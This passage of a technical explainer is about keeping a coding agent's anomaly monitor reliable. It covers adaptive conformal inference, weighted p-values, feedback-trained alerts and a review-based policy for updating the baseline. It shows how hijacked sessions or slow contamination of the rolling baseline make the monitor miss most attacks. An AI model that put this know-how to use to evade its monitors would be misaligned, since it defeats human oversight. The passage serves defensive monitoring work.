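where γ is the step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. With a target of 1%, each alarm lowers the p-value threshold by 0.495 percentage points, so the next alarm needs stronger evidence. Each session without an alarm raises it by 0.005 points.

The p-value threshold can't drift away indefinitely. Below 0, the method flags nothing, so the threshold rises again. Above 1, it flags everything, so the threshold falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T sessions gives

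|share flagged − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, however the distribution shifts. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction because it covers only the average over the stream. It also takes a long time to become useful. With the starting threshold and target both at 1%, the share flagged could differ from the target by up to 20 percentage points after 1,000 sessions and 0.2 points after 100,000.

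The method worked well on stock prices. Gibbs and Candès show results for four stocks, which they chose from twelve because a non-adaptive method had clearly failed on them. The adaptive forecasts stayed close to their 90% target, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

#### Why it doesn't guarantee detection

The guarantee covers the share of all sessions, normal or anomalous, that the method flags. It doesn't limit the false-alarm rate among normal sessions or ensure that the method detects any anomalies.

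For the coding agent, three alarms in a row would take the p-value threshold from 1% to below zero. After that, the method can raise only about one alarm per 100 sessions, so at most 12 in the first 1,000 sessions, whatever they contain. If somebody hijacked 900 of those sessions, at least 888 would go unflagged, and the operator would still see the intended alarm rate of about 1%. The fixed alarm at 15 calls would catch about 757 of the hijacked sessions if hijacking added 20 calls.

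The same thing happens if the method adjusts an alarm threshold measured in calls. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyses this version. The threshold starts at 11.6 calls for a 1% target. If hijacking adds 20 calls to every session from then on, the threshold rises to about 31.6 calls and then flags only 1% of the hijacked sessions.

This behaviour makes sense for forecasting, where the range should allow for every outcome, but in anomaly detection some outcomes should stay outside it. Abbasi and colleagues' recalibration on unlabelled agent sessions had a similar weakness, since it restored the number of alerts but not detection.

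### Newer adaptive methods

The best step size depends on how fast the distribution is changing, which the operator doesn't know. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run several copies of adaptive conformal inference with different step sizes and favour those that have done well recently. Bastani and colleagues criticise the original method because it can reach the right average error rate by alternating between too strict and too lenient. Gibbs and Candès report evidence that their newer version doesn't do this.

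Gui and colleagues prove that tightly controlling the average false-alarm rate has a drawback even when nothing shifts. Over 10,000 normal sessions, an ideal alarm with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% gives 100 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. With the settings above, adaptive conformal inference allows at most 102. The ideal alarm would exceed that limit about 40% of the time, so the adaptive method sometimes has to suppress alarms to stay within it.

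Gui and colleagues require the share flagged to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of its target on any data. For β up to 1/2, an algorithm can meet this requirement and still match the error rate of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data. For β above 1/2, the cumulative error on stable data must grow at least as fast as T^β. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has β = 1, the strictest case.

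*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) presents a method for partial feedback, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents one intended to adapt faster. An anomaly detector that adapts faster can also absorb anomalies into its baseline sooner.

#### Weighted p-values for anomaly detection

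Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, adapt the p-values themselves. They give each past score a weight between 0 and 1 and calculate

p = (1 + total weight of past scores at least as large) / (1 + total weight of all past scores)

The false-alarm rate at threshold α is then at most α plus a penalty for drift. The penalty is a weighted sum of how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new score swapped places with each old one. Giving less weight to outdated scores reduces this penalty but leaves less data. If weights fall by 1% per session, they add up to at most 100, so no p-value can be below about 1%. A false-alarm rate of one in 741 needs a total weight of at least 740, which requires using scores from much further back.

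The method learns its weights by trying to make recent p-values evenly spread between 0 and 1. The tests covered seven collections of time series and used forecasting models already trained on other data. With a model called TiRex, the average false-alarm rate was 8.4%, compared with 10.7% for unweighted conformal p-values. The best threshold for each method was chosen using the true labels, so an operator should expect worse results. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.31 to 0.34, a small gain given how much it varied between datasets.

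Martinez Gil and colleagues observe that when anomalies persist, the method detects the transition and then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution". They count this as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. That is reasonable if an engineer has already responded to the first alarm, but otherwise the method starts treating an unaddressed fault as normal operation.

### Slow contamination of the reference data

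An attacker who can submit sessions can exploit rolling updates by keeping each session only slightly above the current baseline. This can move the baseline until the attacker's intended behaviour looks normal, without any single session having to look suspicious.

An attacker can weaken the alarm by hijacking only some sessions. Suppose hijacking adds 20 calls to 10% of sessions, and the operator includes all the hijacked sessions in the rolling baseline. The baseline ends up 2 calls too high, and an alarm set 15 calls above it detects 73% of hijacked sessions instead of 84%. If the operator also re-estimates the residual standard deviation, it rises from 5 calls to 7.8, and an alarm set three standard deviations above the baseline detects only 14%. Anomalies in the initial reference data can mask themselves in the same way, but rolling updates let an attacker keep adding more.

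The operator can limit the damage by keeping the spread fixed between reviews and capping each user's contribution to the baseline. If one user supplies at most 1% of the baseline's weight, 20 extra calls in each of that user's sessions raise the baseline by only 0.2 calls. An attacker with many accounts can get around the cap, so someone still has to read some sessions.

### Learning from user feedback

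Users can supply some of this review by marking alerts as right or wrong. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a plugin for coding agents that learns from such labels. It scores the user's prompts, not the agent's outputs, by comparing them with short example texts called anchors. Positive anchors describe good working habits, and negative ones describe mistakes, such as assuming a deployment succeeded. The score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest positive anchors minus its average similarity to the three closest negative ones, and a low score triggers an alert.

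Each time a user marks an alert as false, the plugin multiplies the weight of the negative anchor behind it by 0.7 and adds the prompt to the positive anchors. When a user confirms an alert, the plugin multiplies the weight by 1.1 and adds the prompt to the negative anchors. Offsetting one false alert takes almost four confirmed ones, so an anchor loses weight unless at least 79% of its alerts are right. This reduces nuisance alerts, but the threshold is hard to meet when anomalies are rare. Even the coding agent's alarm has a precision of only 38% when one session in 1,000 is an anomaly.

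The loop also depends on users labeling alerts honestly and carefully, because dismissing a correct alert trains the plugin to accept similar prompts. The plugin can't learn from mistakes that never triggered an alert.

As a safeguard, Wang's plugin tests every proposed update on a set of 100 prompts. It accepts the update if the AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and otherwise marks it as marginal. With only 100 prompts, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03. Comparing both versions on the same prompts removes some of that error, but a gain of 0.005 could still easily be chance.

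The test set isn't independent either. Wang wrote the prompts, then raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 by adding ten negative anchors based on prompts that the detector had misclassified. Wang acknowledges that 0.92 therefore doesn't estimate performance on new prompts. In the abstract, Wang reports 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but in the section on that test, Wang writes that the results are still to come. Wang has tried the feedback loop only on synthetic alerts, so its effect in real use is unknown.

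### A policy for updates

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller et al., 2026). The report draws on three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how acting quickly on monitoring results affects the monitoring of drift. The report collects such concerns without measuring how common they are or recommending a procedure. The following policy is workable for the coding agent, though some of the difficulties in the NIST report affect it too.

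1. **Keep a fixed reference beside the rolling baseline.** The operator scores every session against both. In the example where tool use rises by 0.05 calls per session, sessions 51 to 100 average 3.8 calls above the fixed line. That is nearly five standard errors, even though the alarm flags very few of them.

2. **Admit only reviewed sessions.** Reviewers read a random sample and check whether the calls served the user's task. They also admit flagged sessions that prove legitimate. If they review one session in 20 and give each a weight of 0.01, the baseline lags 20 times as far behind a steady change, so a large legitimate change needs a deliberate refit. Review can also be difficult in itself. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of a lack of high-quality ground truth, and one paper the report cites says that labels after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable.

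3. **Refit at version changes.** A new model, system prompt, tool or logging method calls for new reference data. The operator needs to know which version handled each session, but workshop participants reported difficulty with logging across distributed infrastructure. They also found it hard to keep up with rapid releases from vendors. Rerunning the same trusted tasks every week can reveal a change that a vendor hasn't announced.

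4. **Retest before switching.** The operator runs the old and new baselines side by side on reviewed sessions and seeded anomalies that neither baseline has used. The new one takes over only if its false-alarm and detection rates meet targets set in advance. Reusing the same test set for every update would gradually tune the baseline to it, so the operator has to add fresh cases.

5. **Keep old baselines.** Each one is stored with its dates, data, thresholds and reasons for approval. Leest and colleagues found that engineers often record monitoring decisions only in chat messages or personal notes, which makes them hard for others to reuse. If the operator later discovers that a compromised package entered the reference data in May, the April baseline can be restored and used to rescore every session since then.
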